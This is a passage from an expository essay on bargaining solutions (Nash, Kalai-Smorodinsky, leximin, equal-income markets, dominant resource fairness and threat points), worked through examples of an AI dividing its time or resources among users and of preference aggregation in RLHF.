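Suppose Mira and Tom face another decision, in which the AI can do everything Mira wants, everything Tom wants, or a joint project that gives each of them a utility of 0.75. An upgrade then lets the AI do a new project that gives Mira 1 and Tom 0.7. The table shows what happens if the disagreement point is zero for both.

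| | Mira's utility | Tom's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution before the upgrade | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Nash solution after the upgrade | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution before the upgrade | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky solution after the upgrade | 0.77 | 0.77 |

Under the Nash solution, the upgrade hurts Tom, even though it removes no options and, with lotteries, makes more utility available to him than before at nearly every level of Mira's utility. If he could foresee this result, he would have a reason to oppose improving the system.

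Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different set of four axioms also leads to exactly one rule. They kept efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance, and replaced independence with monotonicity. Monotonicity requires that if new options appear and the other person's best possible outcome stays the same, you do not end up worse off. Their rule uses the ideal point, which is the most each person could get while nobody falls below the disagreement point. If $b_i$ is person $i$'s ideal utility, the solution is the best feasible outcome at which

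$$\frac{u_1 - d_1}{b_1 - d_1} = \frac{u_2 - d_2}{b_2 - d_2}.$$

On a graph, the solution is the point where a straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point crosses the outer edge of the feasible set. After the upgrade, the AI reaches this point by holding a lottery in which it has a 77% chance of doing the new project and otherwise does everything Tom wants. When Tom can use only five hours, the rule gives him 3.3 hours and Mira 6.7, because each then has two-thirds of the most they could use. Anyone who thinks Tom shouldn't lose hours for having modest needs will see this as a flaw in the rule.

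Mariotti's *Fair Bargains* raises another difficulty for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In his example, the solution gives one person about 0.78 and the other about 0.69, although 0.725 and 0.80 are also available. If the two scales used the same unit, the rejected outcome would look fairer to anyone who didn't care which person was which, because both its higher and its lower number are larger. Mariotti shows that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that never selects an outcome that another beats in this way, whatever the true units are.

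Mariotti's proof doesn't use independence of irrelevant alternatives, which he considers a standard for one person's rational choices and a poor one for fair arbitration. So an arbitrator who believes that people's utilities are comparable, but can't measure the comparison, has a reason to prefer the Nash solution. Someone who thinks such comparisons are meaningless need not worry about Mariotti's example.

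### Why the cautious person gets less

In the original ten-hour case, Tom's utility is his share of the day, $x$, and Mira's is $\sqrt{1-x}$. We assume the operator switches the system off if they don't agree, so both disagreement utilities are zero.

The Nash solution maximises $x\sqrt{1-x}$. The same $x$ maximises the square of this, $x^2 - x^3$, whose slope is zero when $2x = 3x^2$, so $x = 2/3$. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain. Either person would get a utility of 1 from having the whole day, so $x = \sqrt{1-x}$. Squaring gives $x^2 + x - 1 = 0$, and so $x = (\sqrt{5}-1)/2 \approx 0.618$.

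| Rule | Tom's hours | Mira's hours | Tom's utility | Mira's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 6.18 | 3.82 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Nash | 6.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 0.58 |

The gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions depends on what each person gets if bargaining fails. If Mira and Tom can each fall back on a system worth two hours, the Nash solution gives Mira 4.71 hours and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives her 4.75.

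Mira gets less because of her diminishing returns. Starting from the even split, moving 1% of the day from her to Tom raises his utility by 2% and lowers hers by only about 1%, so the product of their utilities rises. Further transfers keep raising the product until Tom has two-thirds of the day. At that point, moving another 1% would raise his utility by 1.5% and lower hers by about the same percentage.

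Comparing how much risk of a breakdown each person would accept leads to the same result. Suppose Tom holds out for two-thirds of the day and Mira for half. Mira's utility is 0.58 if she gives in and 0.71 if she wins, so holding out is worth it to her only if the chance of ending up with nothing is below 18%. Tom's utility is 0.50 if he gives in and 0.67 if he wins, so he can tolerate a risk of up to 25%. Because Tom can tolerate more risk, Mira is the one under pressure to concede.

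Mira's utility function comes from her choices between gambles. It may reflect that extra hours soon stop being useful to her, or only that she dreads getting nothing. Neither rule distinguishes between these two cases, so Mira may lose hours just because she is cautious. She could also get five hours by claiming that her utility, like Tom's, is proportional to her share. Nash ruled out such bluffs by assuming the bargainers know each other's preferences.

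Kıbrıs reports a general result that Richard Kihlstrom, Alvin Roth and David Schmeidler proved in 1981: when one of two people becomes more averse to risk, the Nash solution moves in the other person's favour. They found the same for the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The result covers bargains over outcomes that are certain, such as a fixed number of hours. Roth and Uriel Rothblum showed in 1982 that risk aversion can be an advantage when the agreements are risky and might leave someone worse off than no deal. For example, if Mira and Tom were planning a joint project that could fail badly, Mira might need a larger share to take part.

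The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives Mira more of the day than the Nash solution does, but still less than half. It is also scale-invariant, because doubling her utility numbers doubles both her gain and her largest possible gain, which leaves the ratio between them the same. Garrido-Merchán, who works through the same division, describes the solution as protecting the risk-averse person, which is true only in comparison with Nash, and as giving up scale invariance, which is incorrect.

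The equal-gains solution, also called the egalitarian solution, does depend on the scale. It gives everyone the same gain in utility. With the numbers above, it happens to give Tom 6.18 hours too. If Mira's utilities ran from 0 to 2, it would give him 8.28. It therefore makes sense only if someone can say how much of Mira's utility equals one unit of Tom's.

### More than two people

The Nash solution extends easily to any number of people, since the AI can multiply all their gains together. The rule that gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain is harder to extend.

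Suppose Mira, Tom and a third user, Lena, share a system that can carry out one of two plans. One plan gives Mira and Lena everything they want and Tom nothing. The other gives Tom and Lena everything they want and Mira nothing. Lena gets what she wants under either plan, so her chance of getting it is always Mira's chance plus Tom's. All three can have the same chance only if that chance is zero, so under the Kalai-Smorodinsky formula the system does nothing. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes this kind of failure, in which everyone is left with the default.

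The usual fix is to drop the requirement of equality and have the AI make the smallest fraction as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. Here it would toss a coin between the plans, so that Mira and Tom each have a utility of one half and Lena has 1. This version is called leximin, and Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, credit it to a 1983 article by Haruo Imai. *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) adopts a similar fix, which considers only efficient outcomes and chooses the one whose smallest fraction is largest.

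Either way, monotonicity no longer holds in full. Han and colleagues cite a 1979 theorem by Roth showing that with three or more parties, no rule can satisfy efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and monotonicity together. For example, with only the two plans above, every efficient outcome gives Lena a utility of 1. If a third plan is added that gives Mira and Tom everything and Lena nothing, the problem becomes symmetric. The only efficient outcome that treats all three users alike then gives each plan a one-third chance, and everyone gets a utility of two-thirds. The new plan therefore makes Lena worse off, although nobody's best possible outcome has changed. Imai's version keeps a weaker monotonicity, which protects a person only when the new options leave the combinations available to everyone else unchanged.

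The two rules also respond differently to the number of people on each side. When Tom copies himself, the Nash solution gives the operas 6.7 hours. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives them only five, because the copies share the benefit and everyone can then have half of their largest possible gain. This removes the reason to make copies, but it also has the unattractive result that Mira would still get half the day if a million people wanted the operas and she alone wanted something else. The Nash solution would give her about 0.036 seconds a day, if everyone values hours in proportion to how many they get.

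### Bargaining in preference learning

Developers of language models already have to combine conflicting judgements. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a reward model learns from people's preferences to give each response a single score. Training then adjusts the language model to raise its expected score, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. A single score can't show that a response pleases some people and offends others. In *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), Cai, Zhao and colleagues give the example of users who disagree about whether an AI should answer controversial social questions directly or take more care to avoid harm and stereotypes.

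One response is to estimate a separate utility for each group and combine the estimates with a bargaining formula. In their survey, Cai and colleagues list Pessimistic Nash Bargaining, a 2024 method, among several such methods. They find that these methods make training fairer and less prone to domination by one group, but that the results depend heavily on which formula developers choose.

Many other methods named after Nash use a different idea of his, the Nash equilibrium. They look for a model whose responses people prefer to any rival model's at least half the time. Suppose 60 of 100 users want direct answers, 40 want gentler ones, and the model can't tell who is asking. Ignoring the penalty for drift, the equilibrium is to answer directly every time, since direct answers win 60% of comparisons. If each user's utility is the chance of getting the style they want, and is zero without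 agreement, the Nash bargaining solution is to answer directly 60% of the time, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is to do so half the time.

Users who know a model will bargain for them also have a reason to exaggerate, as Mira did. Cai and colleagues describe separate work on rules that reward truthful reports.

Han and colleagues apply the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to prediction when several groups have to share one model. The disagreement point is a crude baseline, such as predicting the average income for everyone, and each group's ideal is the model that would suit it best. They tested this by predicting the incomes of workers in North Dakota from age alone. Non-white workers had about ten times as much accuracy to gain as white workers. A standard method, which minimises the largest shortfall from any group's ideal, achieved 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but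 made predictions for white workers worse than the baseline. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution achieved 57% of the possible improvement for each group.

This was an extreme case, but the two groups had roughly similar amounts to gain in only 27% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and predictor. The rule also guarantees that no group does worse than the baseline. Whether equal percentages are fair is still an open question, since 57% of a large improvement is much more than 57% of a small one.

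### Can a fair arbitrator be consistent about gambles?

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, argue that an arbitrator should first rank all the options, including lotteries, and then pick the best. They require this ranking to satisfy the same rationality axioms that economists use for one person's choices between gambles. The important one here is the independence axiom for gambles, which requires that if you prefer A to B, you also prefer a coin toss between A and C to one between B and C. This axiom is different from Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives.

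They prove that no such ranking always agrees with the Nash solution, and that none always agrees with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Suppose the AI must spend the whole day on either Mira's project or Tom's, and each gets a utility of 1 if their own project is chosen and 0 if not. Both rules choose utilities of one half each, which a coin toss provides. To agree with either rule, the arbitrator must therefore prefer the toss to choosing Mira's project. But choosing Mira's project is the same as tossing a coin with her project on both sides, so the two gambles differ only on the side where one has Tom's project and the other has Mira's. By the independence axiom, the arbitrator must then prefer Tom's project to Mira's. The same argument with the names exchanged shows that it must prefer Mira's to Tom's, a contradiction.

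Peitler and Schlag call the result well known and cite versions going back to the 1960s. How much it matters depends on whether a fair arbitrator should obey the independence axiom. Many people would toss a coin because it gives both Mira and Tom a chance, and they would not think it irrational to prefer the coin toss to either project.

The Nash solution also has much of what people want from a rational ranking. It orders outcomes by the product of expected gains, so it never ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. Nakada and Nakamura show more generally that an efficient and continuous rule follows a single complete and consistent ordering exactly when it satisfies a version of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution violates that axiom, so its ranking of two outcomes can change when a third becomes available.

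An AI that can reopen its decisions might not stick to the result of a coin toss. If Mira wins, Tom gains nothing, so the product of their gains is zero, and an AI that looked only at the present would toss again. To prevent this, it would have to commit to the result or count the chance that Tom had before the toss.

Peitler and Schlag's alternative avoids this by adding up people's gains, each as a fraction of that person's largest possible gain. In the coin example, every option scores 1, so giving Mira the whole day without a toss is as good as tossing. In the original division of ten hours, their rule gives Tom 7.5 hours and Mira 2.5, which is worse for her than the Nash solution. It also selects the new project after the upgrade, so the upgrade would still leave Tom worse off.

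## When do the two standards give the same division?

When Mira and Tom divided their ten hours, equal resources gave them five each and the Nash solution gave Tom two-thirds of them. For some other problems, the two standards give exactly the same division. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) applied both to a small example they had devised to test people's moral intuitions.

### Twelve grapefruits and twelve avocados

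Jones and Smith are to share 12 grapefruits and 12 avocados. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of a vitamin from each grapefruit and none from avocados. Smith's gets 50 milligrams from each grapefruit or avocado. Both want as much of the vitamin as possible, care about nothing else in the fruit, and can't trade after the division.

Jones has no use for the avocados, so every efficient division gives them all to Smith, and only the grapefruits are left to divide. If Jones gets $g$ grapefruits, he takes in $100g$ milligrams and Smith takes in $1200 - 50g$. In the table, "from nothing" means that neither gets any fruit without a deal, and "from an equal split" means that each would get six grapefruits and six avocados without one.

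| Rule | Condition on $g$ | Jones's grapefruits | Jones's vitamin (mg) | Smith's vitamin (mg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-income market | both fruits cost the same | 12 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Nash, from nothing | maximise $100g(1200-50g)$ | 12 | 1,200 | 600 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from nothing | $\frac{100g}{1200} = \frac{1200-50g}{1200}$ | 8 | 800 | 800 |
| Nash, from an equal split | maximise $(100g-600)(600-50g)$ | 9 | 900 | 750 |
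| Kalai-Smorodinsky, from an equal split | $\frac{100g-600}{600} = \frac{600-50g}{300}$ | 9 | 900 | 750 |

In the market, the two fruits have to cost the same. If avocados cost more, Smith would buy only grapefruits and the avocados would go unsold. If avocados cost less, Smith would spend his whole budget on the 12 avocados and Jones would spend his on the 12 grapefruits. But their budgets are equal, so the prices would have to be equal too, which contradicts the assumption that avocados cost less. At equal prices each can afford 12 fruits, so Jones buys the grapefruits and Smith buys the avocados.

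The Nash solution from nothing gives the same division. When Jones has all 12 grapefruits, moving one to Smith would cut Jones's intake by a twelfth and raise Smith's by a twelfth, so the move would not increase the product of their intakes.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution starting from nothing gives Jones and Smith each two-thirds of the most he could get. Each would take in 1,200 milligrams if he had all the fruit, so here the rule also happens to equalise their vitamin intake. Yaari and Bar-Hillel also consider a Smith whose body gets only 20 milligrams from each fruit. All the rules in the table divide the fruit as before, so under Kalai-Smorodinsky Jones still takes in 800 milligrams but Smith takes in only 320. A rule that made the worse-off person as well off as possible would cut Jones from eight grapefruits to four.

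The gap between 12 and 8 arises for the same reason as in the earlier case, where Tom could use only five hours. Jones runs out of fruit he can use while Smith still has 600 milligrams. The Nash solution would not change if Jones could have more grapefruits, each taking 50 milligrams from Smith. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution depends on the most that each could use, so Jones's limit reduces his share.

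A bargain that starts from an equal split gives a different division from equal resources. In the market, Jones can swap his six avocados for Smith's six grapefruits, one for one. Smith is indifferent between the fruits, so he gains nothing, and Jones doubles his intake. The bargain instead divides that gain between them, so Jones hands over six avocados and gets only three grapefruits back. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules both give this result because the possible efficient deals lie on a straight line between the best for Jones and the best for Smith, and both rules then choose the midpoint.

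Yaari and Bar-Hillel also consider a starting point where Smith already has the avocados, because nobody else could benefit from them, and Smith and Jones bargain only over the grapefruits. Both formulas then give Jones six grapefruits.

The envy test can't settle which of these divisions is the equal one. Smith has all the avocados in each, and as long as Jones has from 6 to 12 grapefruits, neither man would rather have the other's fruit. To single out the market's answer, economists extend the test to groups. Suppose there are many people like Jones and many like Smith, and everyone gets what the two men get under the 9-grapefruit division. Four Smiths then hold 12 grapefruits and 48 avocados between them. All the members of a group of one Jones and three Smiths would be better off with that fruit than with their own, because the Jones could have ten grapefruits instead of nine and each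 Smith could have 16.7 fruits instead of 15.

This can't happen in the equal-income market, because any four people's bundles together cost the same as any other four people's. Yaari and Bar-Hillel report that, in a large enough population, this market is the only rule under which no group envies another group of the same size.

### Why the largest product is a market outcome

The first two rows of the table match because, when everyone's utility scales in proportion to their bundle, the equal-income market produces the division with the largest product of utilities. Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale proved the original version of this theorem in 1959 while studying racetrack betting, where bettors have fixed budgets and the odds adjust to their bets. Eisenberg generalised it in 1961.

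Scaling in proportion means that someone who gets twice as much of everything has twice the utility. Jones's and Smith's utilities both scale this way, since twice the fruit contains twice the vitamin. The theorem also assumes divisible goods, convex preferences and people who care only about their own bundles. The product is the one the Nash solution maximizes when disagreement leaves everyone with nothing and having nothing gives zero utility.

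*Price-based Resource Allocation for Edge Computing* (2018) sets out a short proof. The division with the largest product also has the largest sum of logarithms, so we can look for the division that achieves

$$\max_x \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln u_i(x_i),$$

where $x_i$ is person $i$'s bundle and nobody can hand out more of a good than exists. Let $p_j$ be the rate at which this maximum would rise if there were slightly more of good $j$. We can treat these numbers as prices. At the best division, each person $i$ who receives some of good $j$ must satisfy

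$$\frac{1}{u_i}\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = p_j .$$

If the left side differed between two people who both receive a good, moving a little of that good to the person with the larger value would raise the sum. For goods that $i$ doesn't receive, the left side is at most $p_j$. So everything a person receives gives them the same extra utility per unit of money, and nothing else would give them more, which means they are buying the best bundle they can afford.

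It remains to show that everyone has the same budget. Multiplying both sides by $x_{ij}$, the amount of good $j$ that $i$ receives, and adding up over all goods gives

$$\frac{1}{u_i}\sum_j x_{ij}\,\frac{\partial u_i}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_j p_j x_{ij}.$$

The right side is the cost of the person's bundle. When utility scales in proportion to the bundle, the sum on the left equals $u_i$ by Euler's theorem, so the left side is 1. Everyone's bundle therefore costs 1, whatever their preferences and however much utility they get from it.

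Enlarging anyone's whole bundle by 1% raises their utility, and therefore the product of utilities, by 1%. If 1% of Jones's bundle were worth more than 1% of Smith's, the AI could raise the product by moving goods from Jones to Smith. In the fruit problem, each grapefruit and each avocado costs one-twelfth, so each man's 12 fruits cost 1.

The theorem also helps compute the market outcome. *Tâtonnement in Homothetic Fisher Markets* (2023) describes a companion problem in which one searches over prices instead of divisions. At any list of prices, the steepest improvement comes from raising each price in proportion to how far demand exceeds supply, and lowering it where supply exceeds demand. Dworkin's auctioneer adjusts prices in much the same way, so he is solving the same optimisation problem one step at a time. An AI that knew people's preferences could solve it directly.

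### When returns diminish at different rates

Tom's utility is proportional to his hours, but Mira's is the square root of her share of the day, so doubling her hours raises her utility by only 41%. The proof therefore fails at the step that uses Euler's theorem. For a square root, the sum on the left is half of $u_i$, so at the Nash solution Mira's hours together cost half as much as Tom's. Because there is only one good, she gets half as many hours as he does, which matches the 3.33 and 6.67 from the formula.

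So the Nash solution still corresponds to a market, but one in which Mira spends half of what Tom does. *Approximating Nash Social Welfare under Rado Valuations* (2020) calls this more general outcome a Gale equilibrium. In it, people may spend less than their budgets but never more. It gives the same result as an ordinary market when utilities scale in proportion to what people receive.

Diminishing returns don't make the two divisions differ if everyone's returns diminish to the same degree. If Tom's utility were also a square root, he and Mira would each spend half their budget and get five hours. The divisions differ because only Mira's returns diminish.

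Mira's attitude to gambles affects the Nash solution but not the market outcome. To predict what she will buy, the auctioneer needs to know only which bundles she prefers to which others, and with one good she prefers more hours to fewer.

More generally, nobody can tell from utilities alone which outcome an equal-income market would produce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economics and Economic Justice* points out. Suppose we swap the two people's attitudes, so that Mira's utility is now her fraction of the day and Tom has diminishing returns, with utility $1-(1-t)^2$ from a fraction $t$. The efficient pairs of utilities are then the same as before. For instance, one efficient plan still gives Mira a utility of 0.50 and Tom 0.75, but Mira now needs five hours to reach hers instead of 2.5.

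| | Mira's hours | Tom's hours | Mira's utility | Tom's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case, equal resources | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Original case, Nash | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Changed case, equal resources | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Changed case, Nash | 5.8 | 4.2 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Any rule that uses only the feasible set and the disagreement point must give the same utilities in both cases, even if that takes different numbers of hours. The market keeps the hours equal and lets the utilities change. No bargaining formula can therefore match the market across all problems, so the Eisenberg-Gale match depends on how people's utilities relate to goods.

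### Sharing processors and memory

Engineers face a version of this problem when several people's programs share a cluster of computers. A program may need a lot of memory and little processing power, or the reverse, so equal shares of everything would leave some of each idle. In *Dominant Resource Fairness* (2011), Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues proposed a rule for such cases that is equivalent to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

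In their example, a cluster has 9 processors and 18 gigabytes of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 gigabytes, and each of user B's needs 3 processors and 1 gigabyte. A user's dominant resource is the one they use the largest fraction of. For A this is memory, since each task uses 22% of the memory and 11% of the processors. For B it is processors. The rule gives A and B equal fractions of their dominant resources and makes those fractions as large as possible.

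If A runs $a$ tasks and B runs $b$, equal dominant shares require $4a/18 = 3b/9$, so $a = 1.5b$. Together the tasks use $a + 3b = 4.5b$ processors. The processors run out first, when all 9 are in use at $b = 2$ and $a = 3$. A then has two-thirds of the memory and B has two-thirds of the processors. Another 4 gigabytes of memory are left over, but neither can use them without more processors.

Alone, A could run 4.5 tasks before running out of memory, and B could run 3 before running out of processors. The rule gives each of them two-thirds of that maximum, which is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution.

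The number of tasks scales in proportion to a user's bundle, so the equal-income market gives the Nash solution, as the theorem requires. It maximises $ab$ subject to both limits:

$$a + 3b \le 9, \qquad 4a + b \le 18.$$

The maximum is where both resources run out, at about 4.1 tasks for A and 1.6 for B. A processor then costs 18 times as much as a gigabyte, which favors A, whose tasks need few processors.

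| | A's tasks | B's tasks | A's share of memory | B's share of processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the cluster each, no trade | 2.25 | 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Equal-income market | 4.1 | 1.6 | 91% | 55% |

Ghodsi and colleagues say that their own rule is fairer here and that the market makes better use of the machines. Both rules leave each user at least as well off as with a private cluster half the size. A cruder rule, which adds up each user's percentages of the two resources and equalises the totals, does not guarantee this. In another of their examples, a cluster has 70 processors and 70 gigabytes. One user needs 2 of each per task, and another needs 1 processor and 2 gigabytes. Under the cruder rule, the first user can run 15 tasks, compared with 17.5 on half the cluster.

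The main advantage that Ghodsi and colleagues claim for dominant resource fairness is that users can't gain by lying about what their tasks need. Suppose B says that each task needs 2 gigabytes when it really needs 1. In the market, this makes memory more expensive. A, who needs a lot of memory, can then afford fewer processors, and B gets some of the processors A gives up. B's share of processors rises from 55% to 60%, which is enough for 1.8 tasks, while A drops from 4.1 tasks to 3.6. B doesn't use the extra memory it receives.

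Under dominant resource fairness, the same lie changes nothing, because B's dominant share still depends on processors and processors still run out first. If B instead claims to need 4 processors per task, it gets 6 processors but only 1.5 gigabytes, enough for 1.5 tasks instead of the 2 it could run by reporting honestly. If B claims to need only 2 processors per task, the rule assigns it three of these smaller tasks, with 6 processors in total, which is still only enough for 2 real tasks.

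Such lies are a practical concern. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a cloud provider that set separate quotas for the map and reduce stages of a computation. Users who found the map quota too low ran their map jobs in the reduce slots. A search company gave dedicated machines to teams that kept them busy enough, so teams ran loops that did nothing.

The protection against lying holds when users report only how much of each resource a task needs, which the operator can often check by measuring what the tasks consume. They aren't asked how much they value a fourth task compared with a third, or whether they would gamble on getting more. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule loses its protection when the answers to such questions affect the division, as they did when Mira bluffed.

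Dominant resource fairness doesn't prevent upgrades from hurting people. If the cluster grew from 9 processors to 36 with the same memory, B could run 12 tasks alone instead of 3, so each of B's tasks would count as a smaller fraction of B's maximum. The rule would then give B 7.2 tasks and A only 2.7, down from 3. A would lose more under the market, falling from 4.1 tasks to 2.25. According to Ghodsi and colleagues, no rule can be efficient, guarantee everyone the equivalent of an equal share of the cluster, and ensure that extra resources never hurt anyone.

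### When people report their own utilities

Yaari and Bar-Hillel assumed that Jones and Smith regard telling the truth as a moral duty. If Jones and Smith don't, and an AI has to rely on what they say they want, the differences between the rules change.

With a single good such as hours, everyone wants more, so people can misrepresent only how quickly their returns diminish. Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this kind of misreporting under the Nash solution. If the AI accepts any report with constant or diminishing returns, and people get nothing without a deal, each person does best to claim that their utility is proportional to their hours, whatever the other person reports. They then get equal shares.

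The Nash formula always favours a claim of constant returns, for the same reason that it gave Mira fewer hours than Tom. Kalai-Smorodinsky also favours this claim. If the whole day has a utility of 1, five hours give a utility of 0.5 to someone with constant returns and more to someone with diminishing returns. The first person appears to have received a smaller fraction of their largest possible gain, so the rule gives them more hours. Mira's bluff therefore gets her five hours under either rule.

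The limit on what people may report is essential. If the AI chose only among fixed divisions of the day and let people claim increasing returns, Tom could say that his utility is the square of his hours. The Nash solution would then give him 6.7 hours if Mira claimed constant returns. She could raise her share to six hours by claiming that her utility is the cube of her hours, and each of them could always gain by exaggerating further.

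Suppose there are several goods, and the AI knows which bundles people prefer but has to ask them about gambles. Under the Nash solution, each person again does best by claiming the weakest diminishing returns that fit their known preferences. If scaling all bundles up or down by the same factor never changes how people rank them, this means claiming that utility grows in proportion to the size of the bundle. By the Eisenberg-Gale theorem, the Nash solution then gives the same division as the equal-income market. People have the same incentive to look bold under Kalai-Smorodinsky, but Jones would still get eight grapefruits under that rule in the fruit problem, because Jones's and Smith's utilities already grow in proportion to bundle size.

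Dividing goods is harder if people can also lie about which ones they like. Suppose Smith claims to get only 10 milligrams from an avocado when he really gets 50. Jones doesn't want the avocados, so Smith will receive them anyway, but his claim makes him seem badly off. The Nash solution and the market both cut Jones to 7.2 grapefruits, and Smith's true intake rises from 600 milligrams to 840. The forest lover in Dworkin's auction gained in the same way.

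Jones can protect himself by claiming to like avocados, which he can't use, as much as grapefruits. Both bargaining rules give each person at least half of the largest utility they claim they could get. Jones claims that only the number of fruits matters to him, so he gets at least 12 of the 24, whatever Smith reports. If Smith truthfully reports that he also values both fruits equally, many divisions are equally good according to the reports, and one of them gives Jones all the grapefruits. That division would raise Jones's share under Kalai-Smorodinsky from 8 grapefruits to 12.

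This is an instance of a general result. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, Sobel (1981) considered two people who divide any number of goods by reporting utility functions with no increasing returns, along with rules for breaking ties. He proved that the division an equal-income market would produce from their true preferences is always a Nash equilibrium of this game, meaning that neither person could gain by changing only their own report. In his version of the market, nobody can ask for more of a good than exists. The proof covers a class of bargaining rules that includes both Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky. Lahiri, in *Fair Allocations and Distortion of Utilities*, found the same when a rule that selects fair allocations replaces the bargaining rule.

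The result doesn't ensure that people will reach this equilibrium, and the fruit problem shows why they might not. If Jones claims to like both fruits equally and Smith claims to like grapefruits very slightly more, the AI will give Smith nearly all the grapefruits and Jones the avocados, which are useless to Jones. Smith loses almost nothing by making this claim. Jones can lie safely only if he can predict how Smith will answer.

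When an AI has to ask people for their utilities, the two standards should therefore differ less than the formulas suggest, at least when two people divide goods for their own use and would otherwise get nothing. People can answer strategically and hide the attitudes to risk that made the Nash solution depart from equal shares. If the AI could infer those attitudes from people's behaviour, the difference would return, and Mira would lose the 1.7 hours she could have kept by lying.

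In a large population, lying about which goods you want becomes less useful in the market. Among a thousand people like Jones and a thousand like Smith, one Smith who pretended not to care for avocados would hardly affect their price. Under the Nash solution, lying about your attitude to risk stays just as useful. If Mira shares a system with a thousand people who each value their hours in proportion to how many they get, the Nash solution gives her half as many hours as each of them, and she can almost double her hours by claiming to be like everyone else.

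## Where should the bargaining start?

Both bargaining rules measure people's gains from the disagreement point, so whoever sets that point strongly influences the result. Suppose Mira and Tom have one day of the AI's time to divide, and each person's utility equals their share of it. If they don't agree, Mira falls back on an older system worth 0.3 of a day to her, and Tom gets nothing. A deal therefore adds 0.7 to their combined utility. The Nash solution splits this gain equally, so Mira gets 0.65 and Tom gets 0.35.

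Now suppose Mira has no older system but can sabotage Tom's other work, which would push his utility down to −0.3. A deal then adds 1.3, and each of them gains 0.65. Mira again ends up with 0.65 and Tom with 0.35. If $d_M$ and $d_T$ are their disagreement utilities, Mira's share is

$$\frac{1 + d_M - d_T}{2},$$

as long as this is between nothing and the whole day. Only the difference between the two fallbacks matters, so the power to hurt Tom is worth as much to Mira as an equally large asset of her own.

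The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the same split when Mira has the older system, but gives her only 0.57 when she threatens sabotage. No threat can get her more than the whole day, so her largest possible gain is 1, while Tom's is 1.3. She still gets more than the half she would get without the threat.

### Threats

Game theorists call the disagreement point a threat point when the parties can shape it by threats. Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) models this. Each side first commits itself to an action to take if the talks fail. Then both sides make demands. If the demands are compatible, both sides get what they asked for. Otherwise, both must carry out their threats. Each side chooses its threat by anticipating the deal that the threat will produce.

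A threat can be useful even if it would hurt the person who makes it. If Mira's sabotage would lower Tom's utility by 0.3 and her own by 0.1, she gets 0.6 of the day. They reach a deal, so she never carries out the sabotage. Nash assumed that threats are binding, because otherwise Tom would doubt that Mira would hurt herself after the talks had failed.

If an AI were going to follow Nash's rule, people would have a reason to acquire the means to hurt each other before anyone switched it on. By the formula above, Mira gains 0.05 of a day from the power to lower Tom's fallback by 0.1, and Tom gains as much from the same power over her. If both acquire this power, the split stays even and they have wasted whatever they spent on it. Advocates of guaranteed equal shares hope to prevent this kind of competition.

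The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite nevertheless used threats to work out a fair division in *Theory of Games as a Tool for the Moral Philosopher* (1955). In his example, Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in neighbouring flats with thin walls, and both can practise only during the same hour each evening. The table gives each man's utilities on his own scale, and the two scales cannot be compared.

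| Who plays | Luke's utility | Matthew's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Luke alone | 7 | 3 |
| Matthew alone | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 2 |

Both men would rather have only one of them play than have both play (noise) or neither play (silence). But Luke prefers silence to noise, and Matthew prefers noise to silence, which puts Matthew in the stronger position. Braithwaite's own formula gave Matthew 26 evenings out of every 43 and Luke 17. In Nash's threat game, both men would threaten to play, and from that starting point the Nash solution gives Luke only 3 evenings in 42. If the starting point were silence instead, the same solution would give him 13 in 42.

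John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that Matthew gets more evenings only because he can put up with the din. If Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, Braithwaite's analysis would let him play whenever he liked. Rawls thought that "to each according to his threat advantage" was not a conception of justice, and that the analysis needed a morally acceptable starting point.

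David Gauthier proposed a starting point in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He barred people from bettering their own position by leaving others worse off than if they had been absent, and he required any such gains to be removed before bargaining starts. Gauthier imagines a society of masters and slaves, where both sides could gain if the masters stopped using force and the slaves kept serving them voluntarily. He argued that the slaves, once free, would have no reason to keep this bargain, because its terms would reflect only the earlier coercion.

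Gauthier's test rules out Mira's sabotage, since Tom would be at zero if she didn't exist, but it lets her keep the advantage of her older system. The test doesn't determine who has a claim to the AI, because each of them would have the whole day if the other didn't exist, and they can't both start with the whole day.

### Choosing a fallback for an AI

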